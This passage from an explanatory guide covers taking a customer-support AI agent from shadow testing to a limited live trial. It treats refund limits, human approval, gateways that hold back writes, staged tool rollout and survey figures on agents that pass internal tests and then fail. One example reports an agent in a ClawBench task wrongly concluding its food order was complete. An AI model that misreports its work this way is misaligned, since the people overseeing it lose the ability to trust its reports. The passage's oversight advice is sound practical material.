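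For a site the agent uses every day, the shop could replace the clicks with a function such as "submit claim", which takes the parcel number and the reason. *Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) argues for such functions because they offer a natural place for checks and controlled execution. The gateway could then hold back a claim as it holds back a refund. Someone has to write and maintain the function, but the live agent benefits from it too.

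### A small live trial instead

A team could skip much of this and let the agent handle a few real cases, with a low refund limit and a colleague who approves each write. If the agent handles 100 complaints with refunds of at most 40 euros each, the shop pays out at most 4,000 euros. That is less than a third of the assumed price of the simulators, and the shop would have paid most of it anyway. If 5% of the refunds are wrong and the colleague misses half of those, the shop loses about 100 euros. In return, the team sees real refusals from the provider and real answers from customers, which a shadow run cannot provide. Approving a good proposal also replaces handling the complaint from scratch, so not all of the colleague's time is extra.

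The research firm Forrester makes a similar case. It calls users the ultimate test of an agent and recommends starting with a group of volunteers or users the company has selected. That works well for an agent that serves employees, but customers with late parcels have rarely volunteered to test one.

Surveys by the technology news site VentureBeat give some reason to distrust tests before release. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers the August survey, which had 140 respondents. Among those whose organisations test before release, 61% had, within the past 12 months, seen at least one agent or other language-model feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. An earlier survey of 157 enterprises put the share at half (VentureBeat, 2026). In the October survey, 42% of those who test said that failures had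 got past their tests, and about half of these reached customers (Kota).

The October result would put the share of organisations with failures that reached customers nearer a fifth than three fifths. Practice is unlikely to have improved that much in two months, so different questions or different respondents probably explain much of the gap. Kota also gives the usual range across the surveys as 42% to 52%, which doesn't fit August's 61%. Plumb notes that the respondents in July and August were separate, self-selected groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members. The percentages count organisations with at least one failure, so a company that releases fifty features is more likely to be counted than one that releases two. The reported figures support the claim that passing internal tests often isn't enough. They don't separate shadow runs from other tests, so they can't show whether a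 shadow run would have caught the failures.

Among surveyed organisations that use autonomous agents, the share that expected to keep human approval of production changes for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August. In October, the 24% that let agents change production without review reported far more failures that testing had missed, although they may simply use more agents.

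The case for preventing all side effects is strongest when mistakes are rare or when no limit can contain the harm. If the agent makes a certain mistake in one complaint out of 200, a live trial of 100 complaints has a 39% chance of including it, and a shadow run of 1,000 has a 99% chance. A spending limit can't stop an email from revealing another customer's address. Human approval also protects less than it seems to, because people who see an agent's proposal tend to go along with it, as the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. A live trial also requires credentials with write access, which can cause damage if they are misplaced.

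For the support agent, the better plan is to run it in shadow for a few weeks with stub replies instead of all three simulators, then hold a small live trial. This reduces the first month's cost from 31,700 to 19,100 euros, and the live trial produces the real refusals that the simulators would have imitated. An agent that can delete servers or write to every customer at once should stay in shadow longer, and the simulators are worth their price for such an agent because a single approved mistake could cost far more.

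### The first real write

Switching to live is risky even after a perfect shadow run, because the interception layer stopped every write before it reached the code that carries it out, so that code has never run. Suppose the agent asks to refund "40", the stub returns a confirmation for 40 euros, and reviewers approve the decision 1,000 times. If the payment provider takes amounts in cents, the first live customer receives 40 cents. A schema check would miss the error, since 40 is a valid number in either unit.

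The same applies to the key that permits refunds, the code that retries after a timeout, and the rules the ticket system runs when a ticket closes. The agent's belief that it has finished can't be relied on. In a ClawBench task, an agent concluded that both items in its food order were correct, but its checkout request lacked the basket's identifying number. The website would have had nothing to deliver, but a stub reply would have confirmed the order.

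The team can run much of this code beforehand. It can send the refund requests recorded in shadow through the real payment function to a test account, and compare the amounts that arrive with the amounts requested. GitHub's guide places a shadow evaluation before production for this purpose, then moves the same workflow into production so that little else changes at launch. The first live case should be a complaint from one of the shop's invented customers, with payment made from the shop's own card.

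The order in which tools go live matters too. If the email tool goes live while the layer still holds back refunds, customers will read that their money is on its way when nobody has sent it. The refund tool should go live first, with a colleague sending the emails by hand until the payments have proved correct. Before the refund tool goes live, the team should delete every refund still waiting from the shadow run.

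The gateway should stay in place after the switch, with only its rule for each tool changed from "hold back" to "forward". The team then keeps the same log and can put a tool back into shadow within seconds. For a case caught halfway, a person still has to check the provider's records to see whether the customer has been paid.
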